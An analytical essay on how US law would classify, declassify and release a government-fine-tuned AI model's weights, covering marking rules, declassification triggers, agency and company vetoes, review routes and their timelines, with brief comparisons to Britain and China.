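Abilities lose their value sooner. In June 2026, Government Executive described Mythos as one of a new class of models built around cyber skills. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had also shown sophisticated cyber abilities. An agency that had secretly built such a model a few months earlier might already have lost most of its lead. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) tells officials to analyse a capability's uniqueness, its technological lead time and the department's ability to protect it. For an AI model, all three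 can change within a year. Abilities can matter to secrecy even when a company owns the model, because a June 2026 executive order sets up classified benchmarks for cyber skills, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026).

A model's existence can itself reveal sensitive information. If a navy has trained a model on the sounds of a particular submarine, the navy must have recordings of that submarine. This reason for secrecy ends when the government acknowledges the model. It never applied to o3 on Venado, because Los Alamos announced the installation.

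The last reason is how people use the model. The Decoder reported that models on classified networks had helped to analyse targets in Iran. A log of such a session could reveal a strike before it happened. A week afterwards it would be far less sensitive, though it might still reveal how analysts choose targets. The Public Interest Declassification Board proposed a "Short-term" marking for tactical information of this kind, which would lapse without further review on a date or after an event. Its example was the ceasefire of 28 February 1991 that ended the ground war against Iraq. Much of the operational record could have been opened that day if somebody had marked it properly at the start.

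The agency might announce the example model's existence in 2026. Public models might match its abilities by 2028, and the operations it supported might finish by 2030. Some of the reports could stay secret until 2051. If the agency puts one marking on all of this information, all of it will stay secret as long as those reports do.

### Dates, events and the most secret ingredient

When classifying information, the official must also decide how long it will stay secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the official first looks for a date or event less than ten years away when the information will stop being sensitive. If there is none, the usual period is ten years. The official may choose a later date, up to 25 years away, only if ten years is too short. For a decision made in 2026, the default is 2036 and the limit is 2051.

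The two exceptions are information that would clearly reveal a human source and information that would clearly reveal the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Both can stay secret for up to 75 years, until 2101 for a report written in 2026. Otherwise an official may extend an earlier date to up to 25 years from the record's origin, but must confirm that the information still meets the standard and try to notify its known holders. If nobody extends the date, the classification lapses. The Federation of American Scientists listed, among the 2009 order's outstanding features, the principle that nothing may stay classified indefinitely.

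Under these rules, each paragraph of a document carries its own marking, so a reviewer can release the unclassified paragraphs and hold back the rest, even though the cover shows the highest level of anything inside. A model's weights cannot be divided into separately marked paragraphs, so whoever marks them from their sources must apply the highest level and the longest duration found among those sources to the entire file.

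The example model was trained on up to a million pages. If 999,999 of them could be declassified in 2036 but the remaining page identified an informant, the weights could stay secret until 2101, even if the model had retained nothing from that page.

The simplest remedy is to leave such pages out. Suppose that reports revealing human sources make up 1% of the training material, or 20 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes. Without them, the model would probably perform almost as well on most tasks, and its latest declassification date would fall from 2101 to 2051. The agency could also train one version on reports that open within ten years and another on the rest. It has to make these choices before training because nobody can later identify which numbers in the model came from a particular report.

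Under the order, classifiers are already supposed to put a small amount of secret material in a separate addendum whenever practicable. Some fine-tuning methods similarly leave the original weights untouched and store the changes in a much smaller file. An agency that used one of these methods would have an unclassified base model and a secret supplement, and could keep a separate supplement for each agency's reports. The model may perform somewhat worse, and the agency may have extra work whenever the base model changes.

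The rules for databases suggest how to handle the model's answers. If a system cannot determine the correct marking for each result, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the page of results to carry the highest classification level in the database by default, with a warning that it may contain less sensitive information. It also forbids staff to use that page as a source for classifying anything else. Applying these rules to the example model would still overclassify millions of harmless answers, but it would stop the error from spreading to the memos that quote them.

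Agencies have their own reason to avoid the highest marking, because a model marked for the most restricted network is hard to share with anyone on the others. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to share customised AI with each other where possible, and orders exchanges of data and models that work across several secure networks. The department was already rolling out military-tuned versions of leading models in September 2026, as Vincent reported, though tuning need not involve secret data.

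### A guide for the example model

Staff who mark material learn of original classification decisions through a classification guide, which is why the Federation of American Scientists compared guides to the "software" of government secrecy. A guide must give a level, a declassification date and a reason for each secret. It may also list what is unclassified, which would help with AI models because staff who find no entry for an item will tend to classify it.

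If the agency has announced the contract and left out the reports that reveal human sources, a short guide for the example model might look like this.

| Part | Reason for secrecy | Level | Event that ends secrecy | Latest date, unless extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the model | None | Unclassified | – | – |
| Company's original weights | None under the order; the contract protects them | Unclassified | – | – |
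| Training reports | Their own contents | As marked, up to Secret | Each report's own event | Each report's own date |
| Fine-tuned weights | What they learned from the reports | Secret | Declassification of the last report used | 2051 |
| Training code | None for general methods | Unclassified, with report titles in a Secret addendum | Declassification of those titles | 2051 |
| Scores on public exams | None | Unclassified | – | – |
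| Scores on secret tests | What the model can do | Secret | A public model matches the score on two separate tests | 2028 |
| Known weaknesses | How to make the model fail | Secret | Retirement of the model and any others with the same weakness | 2036 |
| Records of use | What the agency was doing | Marked by session, up to Secret | End of the operation concerned | 2036 |

Only three of the nine parts are Secret throughout, and of those three, only the weights have to wait for the reports. A historian could study the model's test scores decades before anyone could download the model.

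None of these events or dates would declassify weights that had retained any of the Restricted Data, because that data falls under the Atomic Energy Act. The agency would do well to leave the reports containing it out of the training data too, or to use them only in a separate version of the model. The Department of Defense already requires its officials to coordinate with the office responsible for nuclear matters when a classification guide covers Restricted Data, and that consultation would be most useful before the training run.

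### Can a trigger be trusted?

Naming a declassification event in the guide means the decision is not left to officials who have strong incentives to postpone it. The marking rules require the event to be "reasonably definite and foreseeable", and "when the technology is no longer sensitive" is neither. A public model matching the classified model's performance could qualify if the guide named the test, the score and the office that runs the test.

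Even then, the agency could avoid setting off the trigger by choosing a test that only its own model had trained for, or by never testing any public models. If the test were secret, outsiders could not run it themselves. If it were public, companies would be tempted to raise their models' scores by training them on similar questions, which can improve a score without giving the model the ability the test was supposed to measure.

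A trigger can also go off by chance. Suppose the example model solves 150 of the 200 problems on a secret test. A slightly weaker public model, one that would solve 70% of such problems on average, has about a 7% chance of reaching 150 by luck. If the agency tests ten models of that strength in a year, with independent results, the chance that at least one reaches 150 is about 50%. The guide calls for two tests because requiring the same model to match the score again on 200 fresh problems reduces the chance that any of the ten passes to about 5%.

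If a trigger declassifies a model by mistake, the error need not do serious harm, because declassifying information does not publish it. Until release, the order allows an agency to reclassify information that was declassified by a date or event, with the same senior involvement it requires when somebody has requested the information. To reclassify information after an authorised release, the agency must show that it can reasonably recover it without drawing attention to it, and it could not recover weights that strangers had downloaded. A waiting period of perhaps 90 days between the trigger and any release would therefore let the agency catch most mistakes while it could still correct them.

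A yearly review avoids having to define a triggering event. Agencies must review their classification guidance at least every five years, so a guide written in 2026 could go unreviewed until 2031, several generations of models later. The Department of Defense calls for an earlier review after a significant change in a programme, but relies on officials to notice the change. NSPM-11 is a precedent for more frequent review, because in it the White House told agencies to review their AI policies and guidance every year.

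An official can renew secrecy at the review every December without thinking about it. The existing rule on extensions can help prevent this. The guide above gives the secret test scores a date of 2028, after which they open unless an official with authority extends the classification, so keeping them secret requires someone to act. A busy office could miss the deadline and let a sensitive score become public, but the harm from one stale test score would usually be small. The same approach would be reckless for the weights, because a missed deadline could expose every report at once. For the weights, officials should use the yearly review to decide which reports still prevent release and whether a version without those reports is worth training.

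Somebody also has to notice that the event has happened. The 1991 ceasefire was on television, but only the people who ran a secret test would know that a public model had passed it. The guide should therefore name an office outside the programme to run the test and set a date each year by which it must report.

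## Who may declassify a model

If the classification guide names no trigger for some part of the example model, or the trigger never occurs, an official has to decide whether to declassify that part. American rules divide this decision among many officials, each of whom can refuse for one agency, but the President can approve for nearly all agencies.

### The officials named in the order

Section 3.1 of Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), lets the official who originally classified information declassify it, provided that official still holds the same post and still has original classification authority. The official's successor, or a supervisor of either, may also do so if they have that authority. The head of the originating agency, or its senior official for secrecy, can delegate the power to declassify to others in writing, so an agency can staff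 a review office with people who have never classified anything.

All these people act for the agency where the information originated, so a Navy official cannot declassify a CIA report even if the Navy holds a copy.

Under this rule, who may declassify the weights depends on how they were first marked. If an official made an original decision to classify them, someone seeking their release in 2040 can ask whoever then holds that official's post. If an engineer only copied the marking from the training reports, the weights have no such official, and the power to declassify them lies with the originators of all the reports. The order requires derivative classifiers to list their sources, and for a model trained on up to a million pages, that list may be the only record of whom to ask.

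Officials must declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standard for secrecy. Information that still meets the standard normally stays secret, but the order recognises "exceptional cases" in which the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. Suppose the example model had helped to choose a target that turned out to be a hospital. The head of the agency could publish the model's error rates even though an enemy might learn something from them. Nobody could sue to make the agency publish them.

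Some lesser-known clauses could also affect models. One bars agencies from exempting information from automatic declassification solely because of the type of record that contains it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this clause was meant to counter the CIA's argument that everything in the President's Daily Brief, a morning intelligence summary, was permanently secret because the President had received it. An agency trying to exempt model weights as a class would face the same objection. Another clause applies the duty to declassify to "artifacts" and other materials that are not records, so an agency could not avoid it by arguing that a model is not a record. A third forbids departing officials from having information declassified in order to take it with them, which could matter when an agency's AI staff leave to work for its suppliers.

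The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) can require an agency to declassify information that the agency classified in violation of the order. The agency may appeal to the President, and the information stays classified during the appeal. This power would help if an agency had classified the model's failures because they were embarrassing, but not if the original decision was lawful when made and has since become out of date.

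### The intelligence director and the President

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) can declassify other agencies' information within the intelligence community if it concerns intelligence sources, methods or activities. The director must first consult the head of the agency where the information originated, but does not need that person's agreement. The DNI could declassify the CIA's reports in the example model over the agency's objection, but not an Army maintenance manual unrelated to intelligence.

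The President's power is much broader. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 case about a worker's security clearance, the Supreme Court traced presidential control of classified information to the Constitution. President Trump appeared to borrow the Court's wording in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Permit Access to National Security Information* (2017). In 1994 President Clinton declassified about 45 million pages at the National Archives with a single order. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, recounts this in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (2022) and found no sign that anyone at the time disputed Clinton's power to do it.

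It is less clear whether a president must follow any procedure. After the FBI found classified papers at Trump's Florida home in 2022, his lawyers claimed that a "standing order" had declassified whatever he took there. Wellerstein replied that a real declassification leaves a record and applies to the information wherever it appears, not just to one person's copies. On that view, a president who declassified a report would also declassify whatever the example model had retained from it, but the rest of the weights would stay secret.

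### Pulte and the election documents

In June 2026 Trump made Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte had no national security experience and kept his housing job. On 1 July Trump told reporters that Pulte would be there for "maybe a month or two months" and recalled telling him, "You can declassify whatever you want". When asked whether that included records on the 2020 election, Trump said it did, according to Reuters' *Trump urges acting spy chief to declassify records, including on 2020 election* (2026).

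Under the order, Pulte as acting director could declassify intelligence information after consulting the agencies concerned. That power is narrower than "whatever you want", which makes sense only if Trump was also delegating some of the President's own authority to him. The order requires agency heads to delegate declassification authority in writing, but no court has decided whether a president must do the same. A remark to reporters is weak evidence of what Trump had delegated.

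On 22 June, before the remark, Warner and Himes (2026), the senior Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees, told Pulte to follow established practice, take advice from career officials about the risks, and leave major decisions to a director confirmed by the Senate. On 2 July the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) asked to see in full any intelligence on past elections that the administration was considering for release. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who warned that careless releases could expose cyber tools, damage relations with other countries or get people killed.

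Trump declassified the election documents himself. On 16 July he alleged in a prime-time speech that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The Washington Examiner's *Trump alleges ‘deep state’ suppressed Chinese interference in 2020 election* reported that a White House transparency task force and members of the President's intelligence advisory board had supplied the documents, which the White House put on its website. The release came 16 days after NBC News reported that the task force was gathering material.

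Many of the documents appeared to show the opposite of what Trump asserted in the speech or had nothing to do with American election infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Trump accuses China of 2020 election interference, contradicting U.S. intel* (2026). PolitiFact's *Fact-checking Trump's address on China, the 2020 election and what documents show* (2026) found that Trump had blurred the difference between what China may have planned and what analysts believed it did. The White House's *SETTING THE RECORD STRAIGHT* (2026) defended the release by saying that officials had deliberately suppressed intelligence about stolen voter data and weak election systems.

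Some of the papers may well have stayed secret too long, and publishing them let reporters check the speech against its sources. But the administration also chose what to leave out. The House Democrats had complained two weeks earlier that the intelligence agencies' January 2025 assessment of foreign threats to the 2024 election was still unpublished, though a statute requires such assessments to be published within 60 days of a federal election cycle.

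A president could release information about a model just as selectively. The White House could publish a secret test on which the example model beat its rivals and withhold three tests that it failed. Releasing the weights makes this harder, because anyone who downloads them can run other tests.

### Nuclear information

The order leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act. Under section 142 of the Act (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*), the Energy Department, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's role, decides which nuclear data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". It must also continuously review Restricted Data for information it can release.

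The Energy Department and the Defense Department must agree to declassify data that relate primarily to the military use of atomic weapons. If they disagree, the President decides. The two departments can also jointly move such data out of the Restricted Data category and protect them as ordinary defence information. Officials call the result "Formerly Restricted Data", a misleading name because the data are still classified and the Act still governs their release. A reviewer would be making a serious mistake to assume that one of the example model's training reports could be released because it carried this label.

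Wellerstein doubts that a president can release Restricted Data without the two departments, because Congress wrote a detailed procedure that makes the President only a tie-breaker. The Act's history supports this view. In 1992 Congress added a clause that let the President publish data about the American nuclear stockpile if Russia and other former Soviet states agreed to do the same, and it removed the clause in 1994. A president who could already publish the data would hardly have needed the clause, although Congress does sometimes legislate just to remove doubt.

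The opposing argument is that if the power to control military secrets comes from the President's constitutional role as commander in chief, Congress may be unable to take it away. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never directly decided how far Congress may limit the executive's control of secrets. The criminal case over the papers Trump kept in Florida might have tested the point, since one of them concerned nuclear weapons, but the case ended without a ruling on the question. *Trump lacked power to declassify secret nuclear arms document, experts say* (Landay, 2023) quotes experts who thought Trump had lacked the authority to declassify that paper even while in office.

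The dispute may matter less in practice than in law. A president who wanted nuclear data released could press the Energy Secretary to approve it, and could replace a secretary who refused. The new secretary would still have to sign a finding that publication posed no undue risk, and later officials could examine that finding.

Whether a model's weights can be Restricted Data is also unsettled. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that they might be if they hold nuclear information that the public could retrieve. In that case the weights, or perhaps only those that carry the information, would be secret from the moment of training. Since nobody can pick out the weights that carry the information, even the narrower reading would probably cover the example model's whole file. If a developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers would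 be secret.

The main precedent for the "born secret" rule is weak. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. According to Wellerstein, the appeal judges seemed to be leaning towards finding the rule unconstitutional when the government dropped the case. That should reassure a private developer more than it helps the example model, because an agency that had trained a model on real Restricted Data would need the Energy Department's consent to declassify it, whatever the courts decided about private publications.

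### Bodies that cannot release other agencies' secrets

The National Archives cannot decide on its own to open the secret files it holds. Under the order, the Archivist declassifies them according to the guides and agreements of the agencies that created them. A record with no clear guidance goes back to its originator, which may send parts of it to other agencies. The drafters of the 2009 order considered letting the Archives' new National Declassification Center open historical records on its own authority, but an official told the Federation of American Scientists that the idea was "a bridge too far". Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, wants Congress to grant that authority for records at least 25 years old. If Congress did, and the Archives had the example model by 2051, the Archivist could decide that year whether to declassify its weights.

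The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) has even less power. It can recommend a release to the President and, like other requesters, appeal to the interagency appeals panel. The PIDB's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) describes nearly two decades of advocacy for records of the official inquiry into the attacks. The records included interviews with senior officials and a 7,000-word summary of what presidential briefings had reported about al-Qaeda. The board appealed for the summary in 2022 and wrote to Trump in June 2026. The National Security Council then ordered a review, agencies went through the records line by line, and the records were released on 11 September.

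Once the White House took an interest, the release took about three months. That was longer than the 16 days for the election papers, but it included the review by career staff that Warner and Himes had asked for. The two episodes suggest that presidential attention can end a long delay without skipping the review. But presidents have limited attention, and an old language model will rarely get as much of it as the 9/11 attacks did.

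Congress can sometimes disclose classified information without the executive's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* distinguishes procedures in which Congress has the last word from those in which the President does. The Senate's procedure comes from Senate Resolution 400, which created its intelligence committee in 1976. If the committee votes to disclose classified information that the executive wants kept secret, it must notify the President. It may publish the information after five days unless the President personally objects in writing and certifies that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If the President objects, the committee can take the dispute to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and may approve disclosure, reject it or let the committee decide.

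This procedure covers only information the committee already has. Senators might well have a briefing on the example model's test results, and could vote to publish them. They are much less likely to have the model's 200 gigabytes of weights, and their staff would struggle to work out what the weights might reveal. In 2014 the committee asked the executive to declassify the summary of its own report on CIA interrogation instead of using this procedure, and then spent months arguing over what to black out.

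Congress can also order a release by statute, with or without the general secrecy law that the Moynihan Commission wanted. For instance, it could require the Defense Department to publish an evaluation of every retired model. However, an agency may miss the deadline, as the overdue assessment of the 2024 election shows.

### Everyone with a say over the example model

An agency has an equity in a record, meaning a right to be consulted before the record is released, if some of the information originated with that agency or if disclosure would affect the agency's work. An agency can therefore have an equity in the example model without supplying any of the reports. Suppose that the reports came from the Navy, the CIA and the Energy Department, and that the Energy Department supplied the Restricted Data.

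| Who has a say | Over what | Who could overrule a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Defence agency that trained the model | Its decision to classify the weights, test scores and records of use | Secretary of Defense or the President |
| Navy | Its reports | Secretary of Defense or the President |
| CIA | Its reports | DNI, after consultation, or the President |
| Energy Department | Its reports, including the Restricted Data | The President for ordinary secrets; for Restricted Data, probably only as a tie-breaker |
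| Defense Department | Restricted Data mainly about the military use of atomic weapons | The President, if the Energy Department disagrees |
| Other agencies | Anything whose release would affect their work, such as a shared collection method | The President |
| Allied governments | Anything they supplied in confidence | The President, at a diplomatic cost |
| The company | Its original weights and trade secrets | Nobody in the classification system |

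When an agency refuses to clear its share of a document, the public usually misses only a few paragraphs. Harper notes that the State Department often approves a document only for the CIA to insist that it stay secret. Even then, the agencies may be able to release the parts that nobody disputes. If the CIA refuses to clear its share of the example model, the whole model stays secret, even if the Navy and the Energy Department have agreed to release it, because nobody can black out the CIA's share of the weights.

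Suppose, for illustration, that the defence agency, the Navy, the CIA, the Energy Department and the company each have an 80% chance of agreeing, and that each decides independently. The chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real agencies watch one another, so unanimous agreement is probably somewhat more likely than that.

If the defence agency had instead kept a separate supplement for each agency's reports, releasing the Navy's supplement would require only the Navy, the defence agency and the company to agree. A CIA refusal would block only the CIA's supplement. The chance of releasing at least one of the three supplements would be about 63%.

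### The company's say

Even if every agency agrees to declassify the weights and the Energy Department clears the Restricted Data, the defence agency may have no right to publish them. An agency that declassifies requested information under the order must release it unless another law allows withholding, and the order leaves other legal protections in place. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from release.

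Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so anyone who downloaded the example model would have something close to the company's original product. The company can block publication unless the defence agency's licence also covers it, and no official with classification authority can overrule the company. Congress could take the rights by law, but the Constitution would probably require the government to pay for them.

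The company's reasons for refusing weaken over time. A model that was worth billions of dollars in 2026 may be obsolete by 2036, but by then the company may have merged, gone bankrupt or sold its rights. If an agency closes without a successor, the order lets whichever agency holds its records declassify them after consulting others with an interest. The order has no similar rule for a supplier that no longer exists, so the defence agency might have to trace the owner of a product that nobody has sold for years.

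The agency can most easily avoid the company's veto before it signs the contract. It could ask for the right to publish the fine-tuned weights once the company stops selling the original model, or at least the right to publish only the changes to the original weights. It could also start from a model whose weights are already public under a licence that lets anyone modify and share them, which would remove the veto.

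### Britain and China

British departments decide when to declassify their own information, and two statutes govern when the public may see it. The Public Records Act 1958, as amended, requires departments to transfer records selected for preservation to the National Archives within 20 years, so a model fine-tuned in 2026 would be due by 2046. The Act defines records to include information conveyed by any means, which could cover a file of weights. A department may keep a record longer for administrative or other special reasons if a minister approves, and ministers have approved this for security and intelligence records in bulk. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not apply to the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It also exempts any information that other departments received from them, with no public interest test until the record reaches the National Archives. If the Ministry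 of Defence had trained a model partly on GCHQ reports, a requester would probably lose without anyone examining whether the weights had retained any of the reports' text.

On paper, China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in February 2024 and in force since that May, sets shorter limits. Unless other rules provide otherwise, secrecy lasts at most 30 years at the highest of three levels, 20 at the middle and 10 at the lowest. A model classified at the middle level in 2026 would therefore be declassified by 2046, five years before the latest ordinary American date. The body that classified the information must review it every year, and that body or its superior may end the secrecy early or extend it before it expires. The law also requires agencies to protect data that become secret only when combined, which could easily apply to training data. It gives the public no way to demand a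 review and provides no independent panel to hear appeals. After the secrecy lapses, the agency can still withhold the model as a "work secret", a category the 2024 revision added for information that is not a state secret but would cause harm if disclosed.

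## The routes to a declassification review and how long they take

American rules, unlike China's, let outsiders demand a review of classified information. They also schedule some reviews without a request. Most of these routes have deadlines, but when an agency misses one, the requester can usually only take the request elsewhere and wait again.

### A challenge from inside

An engineer or analyst with authorised access to the example model can formally challenge its marking. The agency has 120 days to send a first written response and 90 days to answer an internal appeal, according to the copy of the federal rules on CustomsMobile. After a final refusal or a missed deadline, the challenger can take the case to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose decisions bind every agency unless the President overrules them. A challenge filed in January 2027 could reach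 the panel by August.

An insider is well placed to challenge the classification of a model's weights. If a colleague copied "Secret" from the training reports onto the model, an engineer can run tests to find out what in the weights, if anything, is secret, which an outsider cannot do. But few staff ever use the procedure, and a successful challenge would change only the marking, without allowing the engineer to publish the file.

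ISCAP also will not hear a challenge while a court case about the same information is pending, or if the information has gone through a Freedom of Information or mandatory declassification review in the past two years. A journalist who requests the weights in 2027 could unknowingly prevent the engineer from bringing a challenge to ISCAP until at least 2029.

### Mandatory declassification review

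Anyone may ask an agency for a mandatory declassification review, as long as the request describes the material well enough for staff to find it. Outsiders therefore can't request a model they have never heard of, and the order also exempts certain operational files of the intelligence agencies. Otherwise the procedure covers classified information of any kind, so the requester does not have to prove that a model's weights are an "agency record", a test that some requests for software have failed.

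The agency has a year to make an initial decision and 180 days to decide an internal appeal. It typically releases a document with some passages blacked out. A redacted document would be useful for a test report on the example model, but a reviewer with one remaining worry about the weights has to withhold the whole file.

ISCAP has often released material that agencies wanted to withhold, but it had a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). More than half were there because an agency had missed a deadline. Many had never received even an initial decision, so the panel had no agency reasoning to review in hundreds of cases.

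Michael Thomas, ISOO's director, announced reforms that month. Under the most promising one, ISCAP's staff are to look for single rulings that can settle many appeals, and agencies must confirm that they have changed their classification guides to match. According to ISOO (2026), a date in an agency's guide does not bind the panel. If ISCAP ruled that weights do not automatically take the marking of their training data, every agency with a similar model would have to take account of the ruling.

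The panel can also vote to return neglected cases to the agencies. This is a weaker remedy because an agency that ignored a request for a year gets another year, and ISOO sets no penalty for ignoring it again. A decent argument for returning the cases is that a small panel should not have to do every agency's first review. But returned cases stay on the docket, so the total could remain above 1,200 even if the policy works.

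Suppose somebody requests the example model's weights on 1 January 2027 and the agency does not reply. The requester can appeal to ISCAP a year later. The panel's staff then have 30 days to notify the agency, which has 60 days to send its material. If ISCAP returns the case at once, the 30-day notice period and the agency's extra year run until the end of April 2029. If the agency then refuses the request and takes its full 180 days to reject an internal appeal, ISCAP would receive a case it could decide on the merits in late October 2029, almost three years after the request.

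The wait after that depends on how fast the panel works. If it had 600 appeals ahead of this one and decided 100 a year in order of arrival, it would rule in late 2035.

Requesters have deadlines too, and these can start running when an agency fails to answer. William Fernandes, using the records-request site MuckRock, appealed to the FBI in August 2021, waited for an answer, and wrote to ISCAP in December 2023. ISCAP (2023) rejected the appeal because he had only 60 days to file after the FBI's 180 days to respond ran out. By that count, his deadline passed in April 2022, about 20 months before he wrote.

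### Freedom of Information requests and lawsuits

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives agencies 20 working days to decide on an ordinary request and lets the requester ask a judge to review a refusal. But it exempts properly classified information, and judges are reluctant to second-guess an official's prediction of harm to national security. The choice of route matters because, under the Code of Federal Regulations, ISCAP will not take a mandatory review appeal while a federal court is considering the same information, or within two years after a court or the panel has reviewed access to it.

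Lawsuits and records requests over military AI have produced documents about models, with much of the text missing. The Intercept's 400 pages of contracts came from a lawsuit, as did 132 pages on the government's secret framework for testing frontier models. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) calls those 132 pages a very partial disclosure. *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* (404 Media) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory had paid more than $100,000 to a company offering generative AI services, and that it returned whole pages of redactions when a reporter asked for records of the test.

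Even the unclassified parts of the example model may become harder to get. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon proposed a law that would let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a label agencies put on sensitive material that does not qualify as classified. Under that law, the agency could leave its training code and public exam scores unclassified, as a good guide would require, and then use the label to refuse requests for them.

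### Whether weights are an agency record

FOIA covers only "agency records", and judges disagree about when software qualifies. The leading case on commercial software began in 1993, when John Gilmore asked the Energy Department for CLERVER, a video-conferencing program from Sandia National Laboratories, and its source code. He planned to put them on the internet. Orrick (1998), in *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy*, rejected the request on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

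The department did not control CLERVER, because the company running Sandia owned the copyright and the government had only a licence to use it. The program also contained no information about how the department was organised or made decisions. Even if it had been a record, it would have been exempt from disclosure, because nobody would pay for a licence once the program was free online. The U.S. Department of Justice called the ruling the first to expressly recognise the competitive harm from releasing valuable copyrighted software.

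A request for o3's weights on Venado would probably fail on all three grounds. A further obstacle is that a contractor runs Los Alamos. Orrick held that Sandia's operator was not a government agency, though its files could still be agency records if the contract made them government property.

The requester has a better argument with the example model. Earlier judges treated software as a record when an agency used it to decide how to perform audits, or when people needed it to work with a government study's data. Orrick distinguished those cases partly because CLERVER contained no data about the department's operations. An agency that trained a model on its own reports and relied on its answers could hardly claim that the weights revealed nothing about its work.

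The company's rights would be harder to overcome. If the licence restricts what the agency may do with the fine-tuned weights, a judge who followed *Gilmore* would find that the agency does not control them. The commercial exemption has also become easier to use. In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, so a company now mainly has to show that it keeps the information private, and unreleased weights are among the things companies guard most closely.

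An agency can lose control of something it once owned. The Energy Department owned CLERVER's technical documentation until July 1993, when it let Sandia's operator claim the copyright. Gilmore's request arrived five months later, and Orrick held that the documentation was no longer an agency record by then. A contract that gave the company all rights in the fine-tuned weights could have the same effect. If the agency owned a separate file of changes, that file would be much more likely to count as a record.

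None of this is settled law. *Gilmore* is one district judge's decision, which other judges need not follow. An appeals court had earlier treated *Time* magazine's copyrighted photographs of the scene of Martin Luther King's assassination as agency records. In early guidance on electronic records, the U.S. Department of Justice listed the status of software among the most complex questions ever to arise under the Act. In another appeal, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Case No. VFA-0254*, officials could not decide whether the software was a record and sent the question back for more investigation.

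### Automatic declassification, or deletion first

Under the order, permanently valuable records become declassified on 31 December of the year they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. For weights made in 2026, that means the end of 2051.

Agencies can postpone the date. With ISCAP's approval, they can exempt categories of information at 25, 50 and 75 years, and ISOO (2026) issued a new list of the approved exemptions in August. An exemption at 25 years could keep the weights secret until 2076, and one at 50 years until 2101. The order also allows a delay of up to five years for media that are unusually difficult or expensive to review. The weights would fit that description because they are 100 billion unlabelled numbers, though the drafters presumably had old tapes and films in mind. The full delay would move the date to 2056. None of these dates applies to Restricted Data.

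Exempted records then go to systematic review, which has no final deadline. Agencies work through permanently valuable records without waiting for a request, and staff are supposed to start with those that researchers want and those most likely to be releasable. Model weights containing three agencies' secrets would rank low on likelihood of release.

This timetable applies only if the agency still has the model. The National Archives estimates that it keeps only 1% to 3% of federal records permanently. Each agency proposes a schedule stating which of its records are permanent and when it may destroy the others, and the Archivist must approve it. The statutes on federal records do not mention model weights, but they define records broadly, covering machine-readable material in any physical form. Weights that the agency produced therefore probably qualify as records, though an approved schedule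 could still allow the agency to destroy them.

The agency could accurately describe the weights either as software to delete once they are obsolete or as the main product of an important programme. It would have ordinary reasons to prefer the first description. The licence may require deletion when the contract ends, and keeping a retired model on a secret disk adds to what a spy could steal. If the Archivist accepted that description and the agency replaced the model in 2028, it could lawfully delete the weights 23 years before they were due to open. Even if the test reports survived, historians would have no way to check them.

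Federal rules forbid destroying the weights until a records schedule covers them. They also forbid destroying a record subject to a pending FOIA request. A request with no chance of obtaining the model in 2027 might therefore still prevent the model's destruction, at least while the request or a lawsuit over it is pending.

### When each route could end

An agency may also release a model on its own initiative. This is the fastest route, and it can take only months when the White House takes an interest, as it did in the 9/11 records. It is also the least dependable, because there is no deadline and nobody can compel an agency to begin.

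The table assumes that anyone who has to act does so on 1 January 2027, that the agency still has the weights, and that the weights contain no Restricted Data. The slow dates are based on the examples above, and the one for the lawsuit uses the time Gilmore's took from request to ruling.

| Route | Who starts it | First deadline | If the agency cooperates | If the agency resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
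| Agency's own decision | The agency | None | 2027 | Never |
| Insider's challenge | Anyone with authorised access | 120 days | 2027, for a new marking only | Reaches ISCAP in 2027, then waits |
| Mandatory review | Anyone | One year | By the end of 2027 | About 2035 |
| FOIA request and lawsuit | Anyone | 20 working days | 2027 | 2031, probably with a refusal |
| Automatic declassification | Nobody | End of 2051 | End of 2051 | 2056, 2076 or 2101 |
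| Systematic review | The agency | None | After an exemption in 2051 | No limit |

The dates for the weights that assume a cooperative agency are optimistic, because all the other agencies and the company would also have to agree. If the agency resists, no route in the table would get the weights released before 2028, by which time public models might match the example model's abilities.

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, partly because of worries about disinformation, and published the full weights by the end of the year. It is now used as a teaching example. If a government had made GPT-2 and classified it that year, the 25-year rule would keep it secret until the end of 2044.

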